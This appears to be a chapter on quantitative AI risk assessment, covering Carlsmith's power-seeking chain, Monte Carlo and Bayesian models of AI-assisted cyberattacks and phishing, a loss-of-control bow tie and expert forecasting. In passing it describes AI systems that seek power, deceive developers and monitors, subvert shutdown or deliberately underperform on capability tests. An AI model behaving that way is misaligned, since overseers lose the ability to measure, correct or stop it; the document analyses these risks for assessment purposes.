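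A Bayesian network is more flexible. Each node is a variable, such as an attacker's skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. The nodes with arrows pointing into a given node are its "parents". The probability of any complete set of values is:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". One node can be the parent of several others, so the network can represent a cause that several steps share. Analysts can also use it to revise the probabilities of the causes after observing an effect. However, each yes-or-no parent added to a node doubles the number of probabilities they must estimate. A yes-or-no node with three such parents needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values, and a node with ten needs 1,024.

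### When steps depend on each other

Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or 3.1%.

Now suppose that they share a common cause, such as an undiscovered flaw in the way developers train their models, which makes all five steps happen 20% of the time. Each step still has a 50% chance overall. Its chance when the flaw is absent must therefore be 37.5%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The chance of all five steps is now:

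0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^5 = 20.6%

The result is more than six times as high, although none of the five estimates has changed. Almost all of it comes from the flaw, so an assessor would do better to study the flaw than to refine the 50% figures. By themselves, five estimates of 50% are compatible with any likelihood from 0% (if two of the steps never happen together) to 50% (if all five always do).

The multiplication is always correct if each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps. In the example with the flaw, the first step has a 50% chance. The second has a 62.5% chance given the first, and the remaining three have chances of 77.5%, 89.1% and 95.4%, each given all the steps before it. The product of all five is 20.6%. The later numbers are high because each step that happens makes it more likely that the flaw exists. Few people would intuitively estimate 95.4% for a step they had just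 given a 50% chance on its own.

A shared cause instead lowers the combined likelihood of alternative routes. In the example of the ten developers, the total risk fell from 9.6% to 1% if one shared flaw decided the outcome for all of them. Ignoring a shared cause therefore underestimates the likelihood of a chain of necessary steps and overestimates that of a set of alternatives. Most assessments contain both chains and alternatives, but Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

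### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of loss of control into a chain of premises is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It covers AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. To estimate the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, Carlsmith assigned each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it.

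| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
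| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and later raised it to more than 10%. According to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that reuses the chain, Carlsmith does not appear to have published the changes to individual steps that produced the increase. Modest changes would be enough, since raising both 40% estimates to 57% and leaving the rest alone gives 10.4%.

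Since the estimates are conditional, Carlsmith did not need to assume independence. But a reader who wants to check them has to imagine some strange situations. The fifth estimate is the likelihood that AI takes over given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which is different from the overall likelihood of a takeover. Governments might by then be alarmed enough to shut the systems down, but earlier safeguards would also have failed, which suggests that later ones might too.

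The main value of Carlsmith's report is that people can say exactly where they disagree with it. A reviewer who thinks 5% is far too high can say which premise's probability they would lower. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* found ten reviewers who had put their own numbers into the report's six steps.

### Long chains and missing routes

One objection to chains like Carlsmith's is that they make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, on the assumption that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Silver's flat 50% did not account for the fact that Trump's success at one stage was a good reason to expect success at the next, although one surprising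 win does not prove that 2% was wrong.

People may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If an event really has a 50% chance and someone splits it into ten equally likely steps, each step must have a conditional probability of about 93.3%. An estimator who says 90% for each step gets 35% for the event. With 30 steps at 90% each, the estimate would be 4%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides some evidence on the size of this effect. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk on the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once someone has invented artificial general intelligence, and on six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The average direct answer was 23.2%, but multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question lowered the answer by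 about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the smaller one. The difference is noticeable but small compared with the disagreements between respondents, and the survey does not show which answer was closer to the truth.

The other objection is that a single chain gives the likelihood of only one route to catastrophe. One step in the survey's chain is that nobody deliberately orders an AI to do something catastrophic, and the average answer was 62.5%. The calculation treats the other 37.5% as safe, although it includes people using AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose. The essay also points out that the chain covers only one AI system. If people contain that one, they may still fail to contain the next.

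Engineers can represent the missing routes by adding a "leak" to an OR gate, which serves the same purpose as the catch-all entry in a risk register. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the leak is important but sets it to zero for simplicity.

Both objections suggest that chains give answers that are too low, but the answers can also be too high. An assessor might forget an obstacle, such as the attacker's need for money, or overestimate the probability of several steps. Murray and colleagues offer sensible rules for choosing the steps. They keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, but leave out any step that is not strictly necessary for the outcome or that repeats an earlier cause of failure. They also stop splitting when it would force experts to specify one particular mechanism. An expert who knows how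 often spies get into a network may answer that question better than five questions about how they do it.

A direct estimate has no visible steps to criticise, so its errors are harder to find than a chain's. It is more practical to make both estimates. If someone's chain gives 2% and their direct estimate is 20%, they have missed a route to the catastrophe, forgotten that each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, or never had a good reason for the 20%.

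### Spreading uncertainty over the inputs

An assessor who is unsure of a step's probability can give it a range, such as 10% to 60%, instead of a single number. Monte Carlo simulation then draws a new value for every step in each round.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used this method to argue that people had greatly overestimated the danger from AI. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation picked one survey respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers, which usually came from different people. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers for each step.

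When probabilities are multiplied, one very low value makes the result very low, and no high value can offset it. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth draw of 100% leaves the result unchanged. Low results are therefore common when people's answers differ by factors of ten or more.

But the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the type of average. If the draws for different steps are independent, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means. With enough draws, the simulation's ordinary mean would therefore still be 18.7%, with the few very high results offsetting the many low ones.

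Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bags you draw from. One bag has 1 red ball in 1,000 and the other has 300 in 1,000. Your chance of drawing a red ball is the ordinary mean of 0.1% and 30%, which is 15.05%. The geometric mean is only 1.7%, and if a red ball meant a catastrophe, it would be foolish to spend on protection as if that were the chance. An assessor who regards the simulated results as possible worlds should use the ordinary mean for the same reason. There may be a better case for the geometric mean when combining several people's opinions about one probability, but that case depends on whose judgement to trust, which cannot be settled by simulation.

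The essay's other conclusion, that if the risk is either tiny or very high it is very useful to find out which, is more convincing. A government that learned it had the 30% bag would act very differently from one that had the 0.1% bag, and neither would act as if the risk were 15%.

Mixing answers from different people causes a separate problem. Suppose one respondent gives 90% for each of six steps and another gives 50%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53.1% and 1.6%, which average 27.3%. If the simulation mixes their answers across steps, the average falls to 0.7^6, or 11.8%, because mixing removes the correlation between one person's answers. The same effect could explain part of the gap between the survey's 23.2% and 18.7%. The essay acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

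It also considers the objection that anyone could produce an arbitrarily low risk by adding more uncertain steps. Merging the six steps into four left the geometric mean largely unchanged, though it reduced the share of extremely low results. This suggests the low figure did not depend on one unnecessary step. But the merged version used the same answers and the same independent draws, so it could not reveal a problem with either.

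### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed application of decomposition to AI risk so far concerns cybercrime, where both attacks and losses have a record. Murray and colleagues work mainly at SaferAI, a risk management organisation. Their method has six steps:

1. They choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. They break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
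3. They estimate the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. They combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to top-level state spies. In each scenario, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors. The numbers in this example are invented:

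| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try this attack | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $16 million | $81 million |

The total rises fivefold even though each factor rises by only half. A developer that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would have missed most of the change.

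The chance that an attack succeeds is itself calculated from a chain of steps, which Murray and colleagues took from MITRE ATT&CK. This widely used catalogue sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario does. For each tactic, the experts estimated the chance of success given that the previous tactic had succeeded and that the attacker had a model with a certain benchmark score. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

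The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. For each quantity, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They answered questions such as "If this were the hardest task a model could do, how likely would a criminal group with that model be to succeed at this step?" Drawing a line through the five answers gives an estimate for models with other scores, including models that do not exist yet. However, neither benchmark tests a model's ability to deceive people, so the researchers had to extrapolate from technical tasks for steps that depend on deception.

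#### Turning answers into distributions

Experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of answers. For probabilities they used the Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and can be heavily skewed in either direction. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). With α = 2 and β = 8, for example, the mean is 20%, but values near 10% are the most likely.

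For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution defined by a chosen minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an expert thinks the most likely number of groups is 20, but it could be as low as 10 or as high as 90, the mean is 30. The long upper tail makes the mean 50% higher than the best guess.

In each round of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, whereas *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* mixed draws from different experts.

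#### What the models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all in the scenario where amateurs send deceptive emails. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 55% of the Cybench tasks, and the best BountyBench score was 12.5%. A model able to do every task in both benchmarks raised the risk significantly further. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

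Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and a language model simulating experts produced the rest of the estimates. For the scenario that both assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher than the model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

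In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts suggested that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the PERT example above, cutting the maximum from 90 groups to 30 would lower the mean from 30 to 20 without changing the best guess. Some of the apparent benefit to defenders may therefore have come from estimates that left out unlikely but high values.

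The nine models include some dependencies but omit others. For example, they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although attackers who are more likely to succeed will probably attract imitators. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 attackers who each have a 2% chance of success and one with 300 attackers who each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is the average of 2 and 30, which is 16. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives 200 × 6%, or only 12.

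Murray and colleagues identify a larger shared cause in the tests. If testers fail to draw out what a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate that depends on its score will be too low. They expect this possibility would outweigh any other input if it were included. The risk models also assume that attackers can get past a developer's safeguards, and they largely leave out how defenders might use AI. Both could make the estimates too high.

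They believe the method will also work for biological weapons and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The pandemic fits the four factors reasonably well, since it has attackers, attempts, a chain of steps and a measurable harm. For loss of control, there is no record of "attempts per year" and no baseline to measure in the third step of the method.

### A network that learns from evidence

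*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers decide when to add safeguards by tracking the chance of harm in a Bayesian network. Developers usually base this decision on what a model can do. The network would combine benchmark scores, crime reports and expert judgement, and would be updated as new evidence arrives.

Their example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that appear to come from someone the victim trusts. The network includes offensive variables, such as how well an AI writes, and defensive ones, such as email filters. Its final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. The published network is only an illustration. A smaller one shows how the calculation works.

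Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in emails that an AI had researched and written for them personally, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Suppose that 30% of the phishing emails sent to a company are personalised, and that its filter lets through 10% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. The chance that a given email leads to a click is:

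0.3 × 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.12 = 2.04%

If the personalised share doubles to 60%, the chance of a click rises to 3.48%. Analysts can also use the network to infer a likely cause from an outcome. When an employee clicks on a phishing link, the probability that the email was personalised is 1.62/2.04, or 79%, although only 30% of the emails sent were personalised. A security team could use this to decide what to investigate first.

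The team can also update the inputs as data arrive. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of observations. If an expert says 20% and the team gives this the weight of ten cases, the opinion counts as two successful attacks in ten. If attackers then succeed in three out of ten real tests, the estimate becomes (2 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 25%. After 1,000 tests, the original opinion would hardly matter. Phishing provides plenty of such data, but an opinion about a permanent loss of control would keep its full weight indefinitely. Tests could still update parts of that network, such as how often monitoring catches a forbidden action.

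Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to convert a test result into a probability. A model's score of 80% on a writing test does not mean that 80% of employees will believe its emails. Somebody has to judge how the score relates to the probability. Reports from security companies may exaggerate the threats that their products address. The network's structure needs regular updates, as do its numbers. A diagram designed for email would miss a scam that begins with a text message and continues with a phone call in a manager's voice.

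### A bow tie for loss of control

A June 2026 preprint uses a bow tie to estimate the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats, including AI that improves itself rapidly, AI that deceives its developers and people who turn AI into a weapon. Each threat has a base probability of between 10% and 20%, and two or three barriers that fail between 40% and 65% of the time. Deception, for example, has a base probability of 20% and three barriers that fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, so the path contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%.

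Adding the central values of the six paths gives 12.4%. A simulation with 1,000 rounds gave a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. This interval is narrow for an event with no precedent, mainly because of two independence assumptions.

The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but an AI that can deceive the researchers who train it can probably also deceive the people who monitor it. If the barriers in each path fail together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the deception path contributes 0.2 × 0.45, or 9%, and the total for all six paths rises from 12.4% to about 38%. The true likelihood could be anywhere between these two totals, or below 12.4% if the failure of one barrier prompts people to strengthen the others.

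The simulation also draws all 23 inputs independently, so in almost every round some are high, others are low, and the errors largely cancel out. Real errors may not cancel, because someone who is too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about the rest. The total is 4.3% if every input is at the bottom of its stated range and 30.1% if every input is at the top. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving just the six base probabilities together changed the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the interval.

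By comparison, the decision to add the likelihoods of the six threats matters little. Addition is correct only if no two paths can succeed together, but treating the paths as independent reduces the total just from 12.4% to 11.8%.

The inputs are a more serious problem. Many were inferred from the literature, and according to the notes beside them, often no source gives the figure. The 18% for power-seeking AI came from a survey in which the median estimate, for extinction, was 5%. The failure rate for containing an AI is based partly on role-playing games in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. One of the six threats, an AI that subverts its shutdown mechanism, is close to a loss of control itself, so its base probability already includes much of what the bow tie is supposed to calculate.

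The preprint cites its agreement with expert surveys as support for its result, although many of its inputs came from those surveys and Carlsmith's report.

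## Likelihoods from experts, forecasters and AI models

Most inputs to these risk models come from people's opinions, and public statements about AI catastrophe are often too vague to use. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But things could also go badly without extinction, for example through a lasting dictatorship. An assessor needs to know which event the 25% refers to before entering it in a risk register.

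Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. He has explained that this figure takes into account the views of people who are less worried, and that his own estimate is above 50%. An assessor who averaged Hinton's public figure with those people's estimates would count their opinions twice.

### From opinions to estimates

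Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability judgements from people and combining them. The assessor first writes a question whose answer someone else could later determine. "Will people lose control of AI?" is too vague. "Before 2036, will any AI system keep running for 30 days after its developer orders a shutdown?" can have a clear answer, but it leaves out systems that nobody tries to shut down. A precise question about loss of control nearly always omits some of what people fear, so the assessor may need several questions.

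The assessor also has to report the exact question that people answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. In one question, the experts estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the report first presented as the probability of the scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, corrected the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. An expert who thinks rapid progress is almost impossible could still answer 23% if they expect about a quarter of the panel to conclude wrongly that it had happened.

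Each expert first answers privately, because a confident or senior colleague who speaks early can pull the group towards one number. The experts then exchange reasons, usually anonymously. For example, one may explain that a laboratory step takes months of practice, and another may realise that they misread the question. Everyone then revises their estimate privately, and the assessor combines the final answers.

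In the Delphi technique, experts exchange information and revise their estimates over several rounds. In an early experiment at the RAND Corporation, published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The estimates had converged considerably, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate. Estimates can converge without anyone learning anything, since the spread halves if everyone moves halfway towards the median.

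### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The assessor mixes the questions of interest with "seed" questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the assessor knows or will soon know. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that the truth should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.

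The assessor compares these expected shares, p, with the shares s that the expert achieved on N seed questions:

D = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Here are three experts who each answered 20 seed questions:

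| True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 |

The third expert's ranges were much too narrow, since half the true answers fell outside them. Cooke's method weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, but gives zero weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. If these three experts had equal information scores, the first would get about 91% of the total weight, the second 9% and the third almost nothing.

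The method suits some inputs to a risk model, such as the number of months a biology graduate would need to complete a laboratory procedure with an AI model's help, because other laboratory times can serve as seed questions. But an expert who gives good ranges for laboratory times may not understand terrorists' intentions. For a permanent loss of control, the nearest seed questions would concern ordinary AI failures, and an expert could be well calibrated on those but badly wrong about loss of control. Jackson and colleagues say it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts even for the ordinary inputs to a Bayesian network.

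### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the likelihood of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. Their mean is 10.4% and their median is 1%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.428571)^(1/3) = 0.0163

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.0163/1.0163, or 1.6%. A safety measure that is worth its cost only if the likelihood is above 3% would therefore be justified under the mean but not under the other two rules, even though all three use the same expert estimates.

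Each rule is sensitive to different people:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 20.4% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.16% |

The highest estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. If the lowest of three estimates falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of ten. If the lowest estimate falls to zero, so does the geometric mean. Neither change affects the median, which limits the influence of an unreliable expert but also of one who has noticed something the others missed.

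As with the two bags of balls, the mean is the right rule if the assessor thinks one of the three experts is correct and has no idea which. The case for the geometric mean of odds comes from Bayes' theorem. Suppose all three experts see evidence that triples the odds of a catastrophe. Their estimates become 0.3%, 2.9% and 56%, with a mean of 19.8%. If the assessor had averaged the original estimates first and then applied the evidence to their 10.4% mean, the result would have been 25.8%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.7% in either order, which is a reason to prefer it when the experts differ mainly in how they weigh shared evidence.

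An assessor rarely knows which of these situations applies. It is therefore safer to choose the rule for combining estimates before seeing them, for the same reason that ISO asks organisations to set risk criteria early. It is also safer to publish the individual estimates so that readers can apply a different rule.

### The 2022 tournament and its follow-ups

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months of 2022 forecasting and debating. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events, usually over a year or two. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

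According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts put a 20% chance on a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance on human extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, and the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The superforecasters put a 0.8% chance on an engineered pathogen killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100, with or without AI help.

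The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. Participants who were better at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. That is weak evidence that the risks are low, because being good at this means knowing other people's opinions. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of argument with people who were rewarded for persuading them.

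*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring them closer, but one of the best they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their dispute was about timing, because they agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

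The question's wording also widened the gap between the two groups. The organisers counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, defined as at least a million years with a population below a million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. One reader objected that in many takeover scenarios the AI systems run a booming economy and keep some people alive, so the takeover would not count. The organisers replied that they had wanted to include an unrecoverable dystopia but found no satisfactory way to decide whether one had happened. When they asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the groups' medians were 32% and 1%, and the ratio between them fell from about 170 to 32.

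### The expert panel and the study of biological risk

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel of 339 experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. This definition excludes a permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

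| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

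For the AI-assisted pandemic, the institute ran a separate study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3% as things stood, and 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. If the yearly chances stay the same, the chance over ten years would be about 14% instead of 3%. The experts' estimate fell to 0.4% a year with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models.

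This study gives an assessor a baseline, an uplift, a stated condition and an estimate of what two controls would achieve, which is more informative than a single probability of doom. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists in April 2025. The experts were wrong about when the condition would be met, though their estimate of the risk under it may still be sound.

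### The 2026 Delphi study

The highest recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 types of AI risk, and each expert rated only the types they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons other experts had given anonymously.

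The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, a category that includes engineered pathogens, malware and autonomous weapons. Both figures fell to 12% in a scenario with "pragmatic" measures. The estimate for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, fell by 8 points to 9%.

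The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but even a narrow interval would not mean the experts were right. The 18 risk categories also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, a conclusion Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing here.

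### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The Delphi estimate of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is 70 times the panel's 0.3% for any AI catastrophe over roughly the same five years. But the panel counted only events that kill a tenth of humanity, while Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy among the intangible harms.

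The financial threshold is far easier to reach than the one for deaths. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of it. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, or 1% of the death threshold.

Ordinary cybercrime could come close to this threshold. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert on the panel expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation between those figures gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, its share would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues seem to have intended the threshold to include accumulated losses, since they raised it from $10 billion after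 finding that some risks already caused more damage than that.

The panel's forecasts depend heavily on the threshold. The panel also forecast whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the general public 35%. The same experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by then. If the smaller event happened, they thought there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about 16% by 2031, which is some 50 times the panel's 0.3% and close to the Delphi figures.

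| Group | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, median | AI kills 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Panel experts, calculated from medians | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% |
| Delphi experts, mean | Weapons and cyberattacks using AI kill a million people, cost $100 billion or do comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21% |

Some difference remains, because the Delphi experts gave one category a higher probability than the 16%, which covers every kind of AI-driven event and has a much lower threshold for deaths. Several features of the Delphi study would push its figures up. It included political harms, and its 21% assumes that nobody takes further precautions, whereas the panel forecast what would actually happen. It also reported means, while the panel reported medians. A few very high answers can make the mean many times the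 median, as with the three experts above.

The choice of experts may also contribute to the gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Nobody can isolate these effects from the published averages, but definitions appear to account for most of the gap. A series of costly computer worms would satisfy the definition behind the 21%, so an assessor of the AI-assisted pandemic should not use that figure as the chance of a pandemic.

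### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches every week, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute uses the four models that score highest on a broad index of AI capabilities, limited to one per model family, and publishes the median of their answers.

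The models gave these forecasts on 10 September 2026, and the last column has the expert panel's answers to similar questions:

| At least 10% of humanity dies | AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Because of AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Because of AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Because of AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

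The AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%, under the assumption that progress over the next six months would be faster than they had forecast.

The models' clearest advantage is speed. The human panel took three weeks to complete its survey, while an assessor can rerun the models as soon as something important happens. The assessor can also give them hundreds of versions of a question. For instance, an assessor could ask for the chance of 50 deaths, then 100,000, then a million, to see how much the estimate depends on the threshold. The dashboard already covers several thresholds, although it counts economic damage as well as deaths, with $220 billion of damage, for example, equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

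The models also have a good record on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its own benchmark. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench's questions either come from prediction markets or are generated automatically from databases such as stock prices and records of armed conflict.

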